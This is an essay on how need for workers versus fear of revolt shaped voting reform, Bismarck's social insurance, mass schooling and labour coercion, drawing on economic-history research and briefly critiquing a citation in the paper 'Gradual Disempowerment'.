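In 2024 Ukraine lowered the age at which it could mobilise men from 27 to 25. The next year it offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 about $24,000 for a year's service, subsidised mortgages and free university tuition. Older men, who could already be conscripted and were mostly barred from leaving the country, got no comparable signing bonus.

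## Workers' votes: being needed and being able to threaten

Many European workers won the vote while their country was at peace and had no urgent need for soldiers. Britain's Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and none of these reforms followed a war fought by a mass army. Workers could still strike or riot, and social scientists disagree about whether they won the vote because they were needed or because they were feared. It is hard to tell because the same workers were often both needed and able to threaten those in power.

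### Why an elite might give votes and not just money

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, model a country in which a rich minority governs and a poor majority can sometimes seize everything the rich own. If the rich offer nothing, a revolution is worthwhile for the poor when

*μY*/*λ* > *y*.

*Y* is the country's average income, *μ* is the share of the economy that survives a revolution, *λ* is the share of people who are poor, and *y* is a poor person's current income. Nobody revolts in quiet years, because *μ* is high enough to make revolt attractive only in a crisis.

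Suppose that 80 of every 100 people are poor and earn 50 each, while the other 20 earn 300 each. Average income is then 100. If a revolution destroyed half the economy and the poor split the rest, each would get 0.5 × 100 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5, more than the 50 they earned before.

The elite can try to buy peace. Suppose it can tax all incomes at up to 40 per cent, because people would hide their income from a higher tax, and it shares the money equally. A poor person pays 20, gets 40 back and ends up with 70. That beats a revolution, provided the payments continue. But, like the soldiers in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the poor know that an elite that stays in power will stop paying in quiet years. If *q* is the chance of a crisis in any later year, and next year's income is worth 90 per cent as much to people as this year's, the promise is worth a yearly average of

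70 − 20 × 0.9 × (1 − *q*).

| Chance of a crisis in a later year | Value of payments made only in crises | Value of a revolution | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | 62.5 | Extends the vote |
| 75% | 65.5 | 62.5 | Pays in each crisis and keeps power |

With the vote, the poor can tax the rich every year. Each rich person loses 80 a year to this tax, but he would lose everything in a revolution.

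The poor are more likely to get the vote when they seldom threaten revolt. If they threaten it all the time, the elite has to keep paying them, so the poor can believe its promises even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance without real democracy. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) later revised the original result because of a problem with the cases between the two rows of the table. In those cases, the poor may accept a payment now because they expect the vote at the next crisis, which gives the elite a reason to delay granting it.

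Russia provides some evidence for the odd prediction. Castañeda Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, studied the local assemblies that the tsar's government created in the 1860s and found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often in the previous decade.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor win the vote because they can threaten the rich, not because the rich need their labor. The rich get their income from their own property, so if all the poor emigrated, the rich would be just as wealthy and much safer.

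The model also assumes that revolutions always succeed and, like Ticchi and Vindigni's, that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after they gained it through a revolution.

### Stopping production

In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argue that industrialisation promoted democracy mainly by changing the balance of power between classes. Industrialisation weakened landlords and brought workers together in towns and factories, where they could form unions and parties. The middle class often lost interest in wider voting rights once it could vote.

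In *Democracy and the Class Struggle*, the sociologist Adaner Usmani (2018) similarly argues that because governments need a healthy economy for their revenue, they defer to the people who can disrupt it. An investor can do this alone by moving his money, but workers have to act together, which is easier in large workplaces and key industries.

Usmani measured this capacity by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Across dozens of countries, democracy advanced as that share grew, while powerful landlords held democracy back. They had particular reason to resist because they couldn't move their land and often relied on forced labour.

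This measure captures need better than a count of riots would, but it doesn't isolate it, because ten thousand shipyard workers who can strike can also march on parliament. Industrial countries also had more schools, newspapers and cities, which could help people organise even if no employer depended on their work.

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examines who took part in mass movements against governments in about 150 countries between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class than those dominated by other groups, such as peasants. The link was most robust for industrial workers. Neither being able to threaten a regime nor being needed fully explains this, since peasant armies have overthrown plenty of governments and peasants grew most of the food. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig point to both workers'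 ability to organise and their stronger interest in democracy.

Belgian workers held three general strikes for the vote. In April 1893, after parliament rejected votes for all men, about 200,000 people stopped work. Troops and civic guards shot some of them dead. Within a week parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, with extra votes for property owners and the educated, and the electorate grew about tenfold. In 1902 some 300,000 workers struck for equal votes. Troops again killed demonstrators, but this time the government refused to give way and the strike collapsed. A larger, peaceful strike in 1913 won little more than a commission to study the question. Men got equal votes in 1919, after a world war and a revolution in neighbouring Germany.

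Employers presumably needed their workers as much in 1902 as in 1893, and more workers went on strike in 1902. But the 1893 strike had taken the government by surprise, and nobody knew how far the violence would spread. Strikes seem to have worked best when they also raised the prospect of revolt.

### Fear without extra need

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, separated threat from need by testing whether countries extended the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries. A revolution in Paris could frighten the king of Denmark without making Danish employers need more workers. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, in which rival armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of a state for at least a month. Their main estimates use the 16 biggest events and, for each country, exclude those on its own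 territory.

In 12 western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an extra 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a reform that year by 75 per cent, which would take a country with a 4 per cent chance of reform to about 7 per cent. The effect on the share of men who could vote was larger in the long run, because countries seldom took votes away again. An earlier version of *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2011) put the long-run effect at about 33 points.

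Aidt and Jensen account for income, schooling, cities, war and trade. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. But many of the revolutions came in a few waves, around 1830, in 1848 and at the end of the First World War, so the 42 events amount to fewer than 42 separate tests. A foreign revolution can also lead to reform by spreading ideas about who deserves a vote, rather than by frightening rulers. The Danish king seems to have acted more from fear in March 1848, since he made his concessions to a crowd outside his palace as revolutions spread across central Europe.

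The results don't rule out a bargain with soldiers. In the 2011 version, being at war was associated with an immediate rise of about 4 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, although war did not clearly predict when reforms happened.

Recessions also help separate need from threat, because employers need fewer workers, which weakens strikes, while people without jobs have less to lose from revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, expect the threat of revolution to be greatest during recessions. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone (2011) tested this in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, using poor rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa as a source of temporary hardship. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. It is hard to explain this result by saying that employers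 or governments needed people's work more. However, Aidt and Jensen found no clear effect of booms and slumps in nineteenth-century Europe.

Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) covers the whole world from the first representative institutions onwards. Przeworski concludes that poorer men forced governments to give them the vote, whereas parties later extended it to women largely to improve their own electoral prospects. His measure of threat combines strikes with riots and demonstrations, and the data start only after the First World War, so the study is better evidence that governments responded to pressure than of which kind of pressure worked. Wonik Kim (2007) found that strikes in western Europe from 1880 were also associated with reform. But Aidt and Jensen report that this association does not hold once they account for lasting differences between countries or for shocks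 common to all.

Przeworski's null result for army size also held for armies that were about to grow. It need not contradict Ingesson and colleagues, who linked conscription to the vote only in wartime, since a large army in peacetime may give soldiers little leverage. Przeworski did find that governments were much more likely to lower the voting age after wars, which fits the idea that military service gave people a claim to the vote. He counted 158 such changes, 98 of them in countries where the franchise was already universal.

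### Why Parliament passed the 1832 Reform Act

Before 1832, the fast-growing industrial towns of northern England had no members of Parliament of their own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. The Reform Act moved seats to the new towns and gave the vote to better-off householders. Even so, only about 813,000 people out of a population of roughly 24 million could vote.

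Acemoglu and Robinson see the Act as a response to the threat of revolution, and quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in a *Comment*, points out that they combine remarks from different occasions. He argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a complete change in the electoral system, such as votes for all men, rather than an uprising. If Osborne is right, Grey was still making a small concession to head off a larger demand, but the quotation is weak evidence that he feared an uprising.

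The voting record is better evidence. On 22 March 1831 the first version of the bill passed a crucial stage in the Commons by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared the 466 English members who were present. An extra 10,000 people joining violent urban protests in a member's county made him 24 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, while rural violence made no difference. But when Aidt and Franck included the different kinds of pressure in one model, petitions and peaceful meetings for reform still had an effect and violence no longer clearly did.

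Self-interest mattered too. The bill gave the counties more seats and more voters whom landowners could influence, and county members were 27 percentage points more likely to support it. The margin was one vote, so any of these factors could have decided the result.

Peaceful meetings may also have worked partly through fear. More than 100,000 people attended one in Warwickshire in May 1830, and the same people could have gathered to riot. Fear of violence also seems to have mattered at other stages. In separate research, Aidt and Franck found that places close to rural riots were more likely to elect a pro-reform candidate at the 1831 election. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that investors demanded higher interest on British government bonds before the Act, and that rates fell after it passed.

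In May 1832, when the Lords were blocking the final reform bill, reformers urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England, and they took out more than £1 million within days. Merchants had the same kind of leverage over kings. Only people with savings could use it, and the Reform Act gave many of them the vote.

Workers, who had supplied much of the crowd, got almost nothing. In November 1831 the radical *Poor Man's Guardian* compared the government to a rich man who owes 20 men a sovereign each and pays the five strongest and most influential in full, on condition that they keep the other fifteen away. Groups that can threaten a government can therefore lose out if it can win over their allies with smaller concessions.

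### Did the elite want better government?

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* that much of the elite gained from a wider franchise because it changed what politicians had to offer voters. This explanation doesn't require elites to have feared workers or needed them.

Suppose a party has 1,000 coins to spend and 100 people can vote. It can buy drains and clean water, which are worth 12 coins to each voter, or give about 20 coins each to 51 voters and win the election. Politicians will choose the payments, although they average only 10 coins per voter. If 1,000 people can vote, the same money gives a bare majority only 2 coins each, so drains and clean water win more votes. A member of the old elite who can't be sure of being among the 51 is therefore better off letting 900 more people vote.

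Britain's crowded towns needed drains, and Lizzeri and Persico point out that spending on public health rose after the reforms. But Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales*, studied towns' spending on health-related services in 1868, 1871 and 1886 and found that it at first fell as more people could vote locally. It rose only once the electorate was broad. Middle-class voters apparently wanted lower local taxes more than they wanted sewers.

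Aidt and Jensen (2013), in *Democratization and the Size of Government*, found a similar pattern in national revenue in western Europe between 1820 and 1913. Revenue per person rose with the franchise only after about 40 per cent of men could vote, although they warn that the link may not be causal. Spending per person rose more steadily. National totals are a poor test of Lizzeri and Persico's theory, which is about what governments buy rather than how much they spend. The figures for individual towns are stronger evidence against it.

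The theory that the elite wanted a wider electorate to get better government also does not easily explain why Parliament refused the Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for votes for all men. Parliament rejected all three of their petitions, including one in 1842 with more than 3 million signatures. That summer roughly half a million workers went on strike, many of them demanding the vote as well as better wages. The government sent troops by railway, arrested the leaders and waited for hunger to drive people back to work. In 1848, after another revolution in Paris, some 80,000 volunteers signed up as special constables to support the existing order.

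The Chartists are hard to reconcile with any simple explanation of how workers won the vote. Britain needed its workers, and they went on strike and alarmed the government, yet they did not get the vote.

By 1867 the pressure was more moderate and the parties were more divided. Crowds had torn down the railings of Hyde Park in July 1866. In May 1867 reformers defied a ban and met there again, and the government backed down. Eleven days later Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, accepted an amendment that added several hundred thousand voters. He also wanted to deny his Liberal rivals the credit for reform. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and many urban workers could now vote. The Act of 1884 extended similar rules to the countryside and roughly doubled the electorate, but about four in ten men still had no vote.

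### What repression costs

People who lose their jobs can no longer strike, but they can still riot. If strikes won workers the vote, they should lose their leverage when they lose their jobs, whereas if riots won it, mass unemployment might even strengthen them for a time.

Whether either works depends on how expensive it is to crush. Aidt and Jensen add repression to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and find that an elite prefers to extend the vote only if

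*σ* > (*a* − *d*)/(1 − *β*).

Here *σ* is what repression costs each member of the elite, *a* is his yearly income under elite rule, *d* is his yearly income under democracy, and *β* is how much next year's income is worth to him compared with this year's. In the earlier example, democracy costs a rich person 80 a year and *β* is 0.9, so the limit is 800. If repression costs him less than that, he will send in the troops.

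A government that depends on people's work loses revenue when it jails or shoots them, even if they are rioting rather than on strike. Soldiers can quickly clear a square, but few of them can do the work of jailed coal miners. This is one way dependence can protect people who never bargain. It also means that people's threats may lose some of their force when their work is no longer needed.

In the winter of 1830–31, English farm labourers were able to threaten farmers who had little need for them. Work was already short when farmers began using threshing machines, which took away one of the labourers' main winter jobs. In the Swing riots, labourers smashed machines, burned hayricks and demanded higher wages. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Farmers had more men than they could employ, so they hardly missed those who were gone. The journalist William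 Cobbett, whom Aidt and Franck quote, thought the Reform Bill owed more to these labourers than to the rest of the nation put together, but most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

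## Mass schooling and Bismarck's social insurance

In 1883, Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, passed a law that made health insurance compulsory for industrial workers. Britain gave most English farm labourers the vote in 1884 but had no similar law until 1911. The German government needed the Reichstag's consent for new laws, but voters could not remove the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who answered to the emperor.

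A ruler who does not answer to voters may still provide schools or pensions because he needs healthy, literate workers, fears a revolt, or wants people to be more obedient. These motives overlap, but they point to somewhat different policies. If he mainly needs workers, he should try to protect them from injury and exhaustion, whether or not they are loyal. If he fears a revolt, he should act after unrest and favour the groups most likely to cause more of it. If he wants obedience, he should care what people learn from the benefit and who gets the credit for it.

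### Three insurance laws and a ban on socialism

Germany's Social Democrats won 3.2 per cent of the vote in 1871 and 9.1 per cent in 1877. In 1878 two men tried to kill the emperor, and the government blamed the party without clear evidence. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*, the law that followed banned Social Democratic associations, meetings and newspapers, but Social Democrats could still sit in the Reichstag. Before the law lapsed in 1890, courts sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) reports that the authorities banned more than 200 associations within a year, some of them singing clubs.

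Bismarck then began to combine repression with benefits, and he was open about his reasons. In 1881 he said he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". In 1884 he told the Reichstag that even the modest reforms so far would not exist if so many people weren't afraid of Social Democracy.

| | Sickness (1883) | Accidents (1884) | Old age and invalidity (1889) |
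|---|---|---|---|
| Main groups covered | Industrial workers earning under 2,000 marks a year | Industrial workers, and farm workers from 1886 | Most manual workers, including farm workers and servants |
| Who paid | Workers two thirds, employers one third | Employers | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy |
| Main benefits | A doctor, medicine and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | Two thirds of earnings after total disability, and payments to widows and orphans | A small pension from age 70, or earlier for people too ill to work |

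The accident law was a big change because injured workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault. The old-age pension was worth much less, since only about a third of the Germans who died in 1901 after reaching 15 had lived to 70.

The state paid very little. Khoudour-Castéras (2004), in *The Impact of Bismarck's Social Legislation on German Emigration*, calculates that between 1885 and 1913 employers provided 45 per cent of the three schemes' income, workers 40 per cent and the state 5 per cent, with the rest coming from interest. The economic historian Peter Lindert argues in *Growing Public* (2004) that whether the schemes redistributed anything from rich to poor is unclear. Sick workers got most of their money from healthy ones. Injured workers relied on their sickness funds for the first 13 weeks after an accident, so workers' own contributions paid for most minor injuries.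 Employers may also have recovered some of their share by holding down wages. Real wages rose by 47 per cent between 1880 and 1913 while output per person rose by 83 per cent, though wages can lag behind output for many other reasons.

Bismarck had wanted the state to pay more, so that workers would be grateful to it. His first accident bill, in 1881, included a state subsidy for the lowest-paid, but the Reichstag removed it.

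### Did insurance make workers loyal?

The Social Democrats lost votes after the ban in 1878 and then gained them after the insurance laws.

| Reichstag election | Social Democrats' share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1877 | 9.1% |
| 1878 | 7.6% |
| 1881 | 6.1% |
| 1884 | 9.7% |
| 1887 | 10.1% |
| 1890 | 19.7% |
| 1912 | 34.8% |

These figures do not show whether insurance helped or hurt the party, because the number of workers who might vote for it was growing quickly as German industry expanded. To separate the effect of insurance from that of industrial growth, Kersting uses the fact that about 35 per cent of blue-collar workers in Prussia, by far the largest German state, had health insurance before the 1883 law. Some belonged to factory or craft funds, and miners had their own. The law therefore made much more difference in some places than in others.

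Kersting compared 229 Prussian constituencies over the seven elections from 1874 to 1890, allowing for each one's share of blue-collar workers. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose more where the law insured more people for the first time, by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra 1 per cent of the population that was newly insured. If insurance had made workers loyal, the party should have done worse in those places.

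If two districts each had 100,000 people and the same number of workers, but 7,000 people were newly insured in one and 5,000 in the other, the Social Democrats would gain about 1.6 percentage points more in the first. That is a large difference for a party that averaged less than 6 per cent across these constituencies and elections. The parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose votes where more people were newly insured.

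The effect appeared in the election of October 1884, before the insurance started that December, so workers could not yet have been reacting to the doctors or the sick pay. Kersting attributes the effect to the Social Democrats getting credit for the reform. In their campaigns they quoted Bismarck's admission that fear of them had prompted it, and a police chief reported that workers found their claim to credit believable. They also held more than 1,000 events to promote mutual funds, which workers ran themselves. About 800,000 workers joined these funds in 1885, although employers contributed nothing to them.

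Kersting's method can't show how the Social Democrats would have done without the insurance laws, since it misses any effect that was the same everywhere. The laws could have reduced the party's vote across the whole country, but by less where more people were newly insured. But it is hard to see why the laws would have worked least well where they gave people the most.

Repression had mixed results. Kersting found no sign that the party lost votes in the 30 constituencies where the authorities had banned a socialist organisation. In a 2022 study, Henry Thomson found that expelling socialist leaders from cities did reduce the party's vote.

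Bismarck's policy looks more successful if its aim was to prevent a revolution. According to Macmillan's *The German Empire*, the Social Democrats had given up revolutionary aims for gradual reform by the time they became the largest party in 1912. Insurance probably contributed to this. Social Democrats had voted against all three laws, but *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) reports that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and party members held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies. These posts gave them a stake in the existing state. Growing trade unions and a real chance of winning elections did too, and nobody has measured how much each mattered.

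### How much did Germany need its workers?

Bismarck's opposition to workplace regulation is good evidence that he was not mainly worried about workers' health. A government short of healthy workers would have had good reason to prevent illness and accidents as well as insure people against them. The Social Democrats' programme of 1875 demanded a ten-hour day and an end to Sunday work, but Bismarck opposed legal limits on working hours and stricter factory inspection, which he thought would burden industry. The Reichstag banned most Sunday work in industry in 1891, the year after he resigned.

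The insurance made workers healthier. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) compares death rates among Prussian blue-collar workers and their families with those among public servants, whose benefits did not change. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1884, after which blue-collar deaths fell faster. The paper estimates that by 1900 the insurance had reduced blue-collar mortality by 6 to 11 per cent.

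Bauernschuster and colleagues think the main benefit of the insurance was that its doctors taught poor families how to avoid spreading diseases such as tuberculosis. Doctors had no antibiotics, and higher sick pay was not associated with fewer deaths. Workers who wanted sick pay had to accept home visits from the funds' inspectors, who looked for people pretending to be ill and later also checked that patients took their medicine and obeyed a curfew. In 1896 the Leipzig fund's inspectors made nearly 230,000 visits.

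Employers had more obvious reasons than the government to want healthy workers. Some large firms had set up sickness funds decades earlier, partly to raise productivity and to keep workers loyal and disciplined when many were changing jobs. In *The Politics of Social Risk* (2003), Isabela Mares argues that employers helped to shape social insurance, and that large firms in dangerous industries had the most to gain from sharing its costs. A liability law of 1871 had exposed heavy industry to lawsuits over accidents, and in 1880 Louis Baare, the head of a Bochum steel company, sent the government his own plan for accident insurance.

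Thomas Paster (2013), in *Business and Welfare State Development*, doubts that employers wanted such reforms for their own sake. He argues that employers accepted them when they hoped doing so would calm workers or avoid something worse.

Mares's explanation works best for accident insurance, since Baare's plan would have saved firms like his from being sued. It works less well for sickness insurance. Bauernschuster and colleagues report that employers at first preferred to hire workers who belonged to voluntary funds, because employers did not have to contribute to those funds. Large firms came to like the compulsory scheme partly because their competitors had to pay too. This suggests that many employers valued healthy workers but preferred that others pay for their health.

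Workers could also emigrate, and because Germany needed them, this might have given them leverage. More than half a million Germans arrived in the United States between 1880 and 1882, and German officials and writers worried about losing labour and military strength.

German emigration then fell from an average of 2.5 people per thousand a year between 1865 and 1884 to 1.0 between 1885 and 1913, while emigration from much of the rest of Europe rose. The ratio of American to German real wages was the same in 1913 as in 1867, so American wages had not become less attractive. *Welfare State and Labor Mobility* (Khoudour-Castéras, 2008) argues that insurance acted as an "indirect wage" that persuaded people to stay, because American workers had almost no such protection.

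This explanation doesn't fit well with who emigrated. German History in Documents and Images' *Causes and Effects of Emigration from Germany (1870s–1880s)* portrays the emigrants as mainly farm workers who wanted land of their own. The 1883 law did not cover farm workers, and neither of the later laws gave anyone land. New industrial jobs in Germany and the growing scarcity of cheap land in America could also have reduced emigration. Insurance may have kept some industrial workers in Germany, but that would not show that Bismarck intended it, and his own statements were mostly about socialism.

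### Schools that taught obedience

Prussia's rulers had tried to make people loyal through schools more than a century before Bismarck. Frederick II made primary school compulsory in the countryside in 1763. He wanted country children taught enough that they would not steal or murder, but worried that if they learned too much they would run off to the cities and become clerks. The decree came at the end of the Seven Years' War, and many writers have treated it as a response to military rivalry. The historian James Melton points out that Frederick had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war, and links them to peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s.

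The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that fear of disorder drove much of the growth of primary schooling in Europe and Latin America. Most of that growth happened before democracy, so rulers were not trying to win poor people's votes. Paglayan argues that after a frightening rebellion, more of the elite became willing to pay for schools that would teach children to respect authority and accept their place, because soldiers could end a revolt but not reliably prevent the next one.

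She compared primary school enrolment rates in 40 countries before and after civil wars, using data from 1828 to 2015. Enrolment in countries that had a civil war followed much the same trend as elsewhere before the war, but grew faster afterwards. In the 12 countries where the war took place under a non-democratic government, enrolment averaged 20 per cent beforehand, and 20 years later it was 11 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Banking crises had no such effect, which suggests that disorder mattered, rather than crisis in general. But civil wars often come with other political changes, and enrolment depends on whether parents want to send their children to school as well as on what the government provides.

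Chile's Congress failed to pass national school laws in 1843 and 1849. In 1859, rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama raised an army against the government and were hard to defeat. A month after the war, President Manuel Montt told Congress that disorder was rooted in the ignorance of the masses and that a system of common schools was its most urgent task. In 1860, Congress passed a law that made public schools free, imposed a national curriculum and set up a central inspectorate.

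The government then built schools fastest in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had about a quarter fewer schools without the rebellion. Neighbouring Coquimbo also had mines, but the government had quickly put down its rebels, and the province did not get a similar increase in schools. This counts against the idea that the government mainly wanted better-educated miners. The schools don't look like a concession either, because Atacama's rebels wanted the Church kept out of state affairs, and the government gave their children Catholic teaching and textbooks that taught obedience. The comparison depends heavily on one unusual province, but Montt's change of tone is also striking, since he had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches before the war.

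"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Paglayan's paper to support its claim that universal public education was a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens. But Paglayan's paper mostly supports a different claim, that governments built schools because they feared the people, which is closer to the threat mechanism. She argues against the view that governments mainly wanted a more productive workforce.

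Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a state also depends on people's obedience, and that it would not bother to teach obedience if force were easy to use and reliable. That is reasonable, and Paglayan does think that revolts showed rulers the limits of force. But needing people's obedience is different from needing their work or taxes, and it gives schools a different purpose. A state that depends on skilled workers has a reason to teach them as much as they can use, but Frederick wanted to teach farm children only a little.

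### Factories, armies and voters

Other research links schooling to the need for workers and soldiers. The need for industrial workers does not explain the early period well, because Prussia expanded its schools before it had much industry, while England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged in primary schooling. It explains later cases better. When W. E. Forster introduced England's Elementary Education Act in 1870, he told the Commons that the country's industrial prosperity depended on elementary education. He also mentioned the people who had gained the vote in 1867, so even this case has more than one explanation. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union and several East Asian governments expanded schooling as part of their plans for industry.

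*Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel, Persson and Rouzet, 2019) finds that wars and military threats from other countries made education reforms more likely. France made primary school free and compulsory in 1881 and 1882, about a decade after losing a war to Prussia. Many French people thought Prussia's schools had helped it win. But France had passed its first major primary school law in 1833, when it was at peace abroad, after two years of riots and uprisings at home. In Latin America, only about a quarter of nineteenth-century wars were between states.

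The United States is an exception to this pattern. In *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* (Education Next, 2025), a review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey*, the historian Jonathan Zimmerman points out that almost all white American men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for common schools began. He adds that the country never had a national curriculum or central control of its schools. The American Civil War did not lead to the national school-building that Paglayan finds elsewhere. Southern states did set up school systems after the war, but under pressure from Black citizens who had just gained the vote.

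Zimmerman also asks how anyone can know what motivated the elites. American school reformers did talk about preventing vice and disorder, but politicians who want money for schools may say whatever they think will persuade other politicians, and in Chile in 1859 that would have been fear of another war. Many poor people also wanted schools, because they hoped education would improve their lives. Paglayan's argument is about why governments paid for schools, and she does not claim that the schools made people obedient.

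### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are two of the best-known cases of schools failing to produce lasting obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite both as examples of how schooling and the rule of law under authoritarian governments can lead to democracy.

South Korea and Taiwan both invested heavily in schools. Nearly all South Korean children were in primary school by about 1960, and Taiwan extended free schooling from six years to nine in 1968. Both countries had little oil or other natural wealth and needed literate workers for their export factories. Their governments also seem to have wanted loyalty and obedience. From 1968 South Korean pupils had to memorise a charter of their duties to the nation, and Taiwanese schools taught devotion to the ruling party's leader.

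The claim is weaker on the rule of law. Businesses could mostly count on their property being secure and their contracts being enforced, but Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and tried many civilians in military courts. In 1975 South Korea hanged eight men less than a day after its highest court upheld their sentences. A court cleared them in 2007.

Education probably did help the democracy movements. The number of South Korean university students more than doubled between 1980 and 1985, and students led many of the protests that forced the government to accept direct presidential elections in June 1987. In Taiwan, opposition politicians, many of them lawyers and other graduates, founded an illegal party in 1986. The government tolerated it and lifted martial law the next year. Both governments were also under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for their defence.

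Two successes don't show that schooling usually has this effect. North Korea also schooled nearly all its children, and it is still a dictatorship. In *From Education to Democracy?* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared found that countries where schooling grew faster did not become more democratic than others, after controlling for lasting differences between countries.

For two decades before 1987, South Korean industry depended on its workers, and the government gave them schooling while breaking up independent unions. The workers' biggest wave of strikes, more than 3,000 in all, began only after the government had agreed to free elections.

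## When the need for labour led to coercion

South Korea's government needed its factory workers but still broke up their unions. Other rulers and employers went much further, turning free peasants into serfs, marching villagers to building sites and jailing people for leaving their jobs, largely because they badly needed the work. Labour coercion means obtaining work by force or by using the law to take away workers' alternatives.

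In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a citizen either has a way to leave or doesn't. In practice, a powerful employer can spend money to make leaving harder, and he may be willing to spend more when he needs his workers more.

### Free land and unfree peasants

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, Domar (1970) starts with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. It could not support its army from taxes alone, so it gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But peasants were scarce, and after Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, many left for the better soil there. Great lords lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers demanded that the government stop peasants from moving,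 and it gradually did.

Domar argues that where anyone can get good land, a landowner has to pay a hired man at least what the man could earn on his own farm. That is roughly everything the man produces, so the landowner has nothing left. The landowner can live off his estate without working only if his peasants can't leave. In the strictest version of the theory, a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

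Domar argued that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work the land, but not all three. Scarce labour doesn't determine which two it has. The American North had plenty of land and became a region of family farms. Domar admitted that the outcome depended on what governments did, which he could not predict from his theory.

### How scarcity can help or hurt workers

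Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show that a shortage of workers can either encourage coercion or discourage it. In their model, a landlord chooses how much force to use, *g*, which might mean guards, fences or friendly courts. A worker who rejects his terms gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what she could get elsewhere. If she accepts, her effort, *a*, is the chance that her crop succeeds. The landlord pays her when it succeeds and can punish her when it fails. The payment is

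*w* = *ū* − *g* + *k*,

where *k* is larger the harder he wants her to work.

The landlord pays the worker only when the crop succeeds, and each extra unit of force reduces that payment by one unit. On average, the extra unit therefore saves him *a*, the probability of success. If she works hard enough to succeed nine times in ten, it saves him 0.9, but if she succeeds half the time, it saves only 0.5. He therefore uses more force when he wants more effort.

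The effort he wants depends on *Px* − *ū*, where *x* is the size of a successful crop and *P* is its price. When workers become scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, which makes their effort more valuable to him. But other employers also offer them more, so *ū* rises. Hard work then costs him more, he settles for less of it, and force saves him less. (One might have expected him to use more force on workers with somewhere better to go, but in this model he uses less.)

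Here are invented numbers for two regions that lose the same share of their people to a plague:

| | Before the plague | After it, near strong towns | After it, with weak towns and foreign grain buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful crop | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| What a worker could get elsewhere | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Gap | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| Coercion | | Falls | Rises |

A runaway may also end up with another landlord who uses force. If half of all runaways do, each one-unit increase in the average force landlords use lowers the value of leaving by one unit for every worker. If four in five do, the value falls by four units. Coercion can therefore spread, because each landlord who uses it makes it easier for others to hold their workers.

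The model also implies that a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive landlord, because the landlord gains more from forcing her to work hard. A free worker would usually prefer a more productive employer. But the model leaves out strikes, revolts and landlords' influence over the laws that make coercion easier or harder. These omissions matter a good deal in the most famous historical comparison.

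### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of its people within a few years. English landowners first tried coercion. Under laws of 1349 and 1351, people without other means of support had to accept work at the wages paid before the plague, and courts punished thousands for taking more. In 1381 rebels marched on London and demanded an end to serfdom. The king promised it, then broke his promise once the danger had passed. Yet by about 1500 serfdom had mostly disappeared from England, largely because peasants kept leaving for lords who offered better terms.

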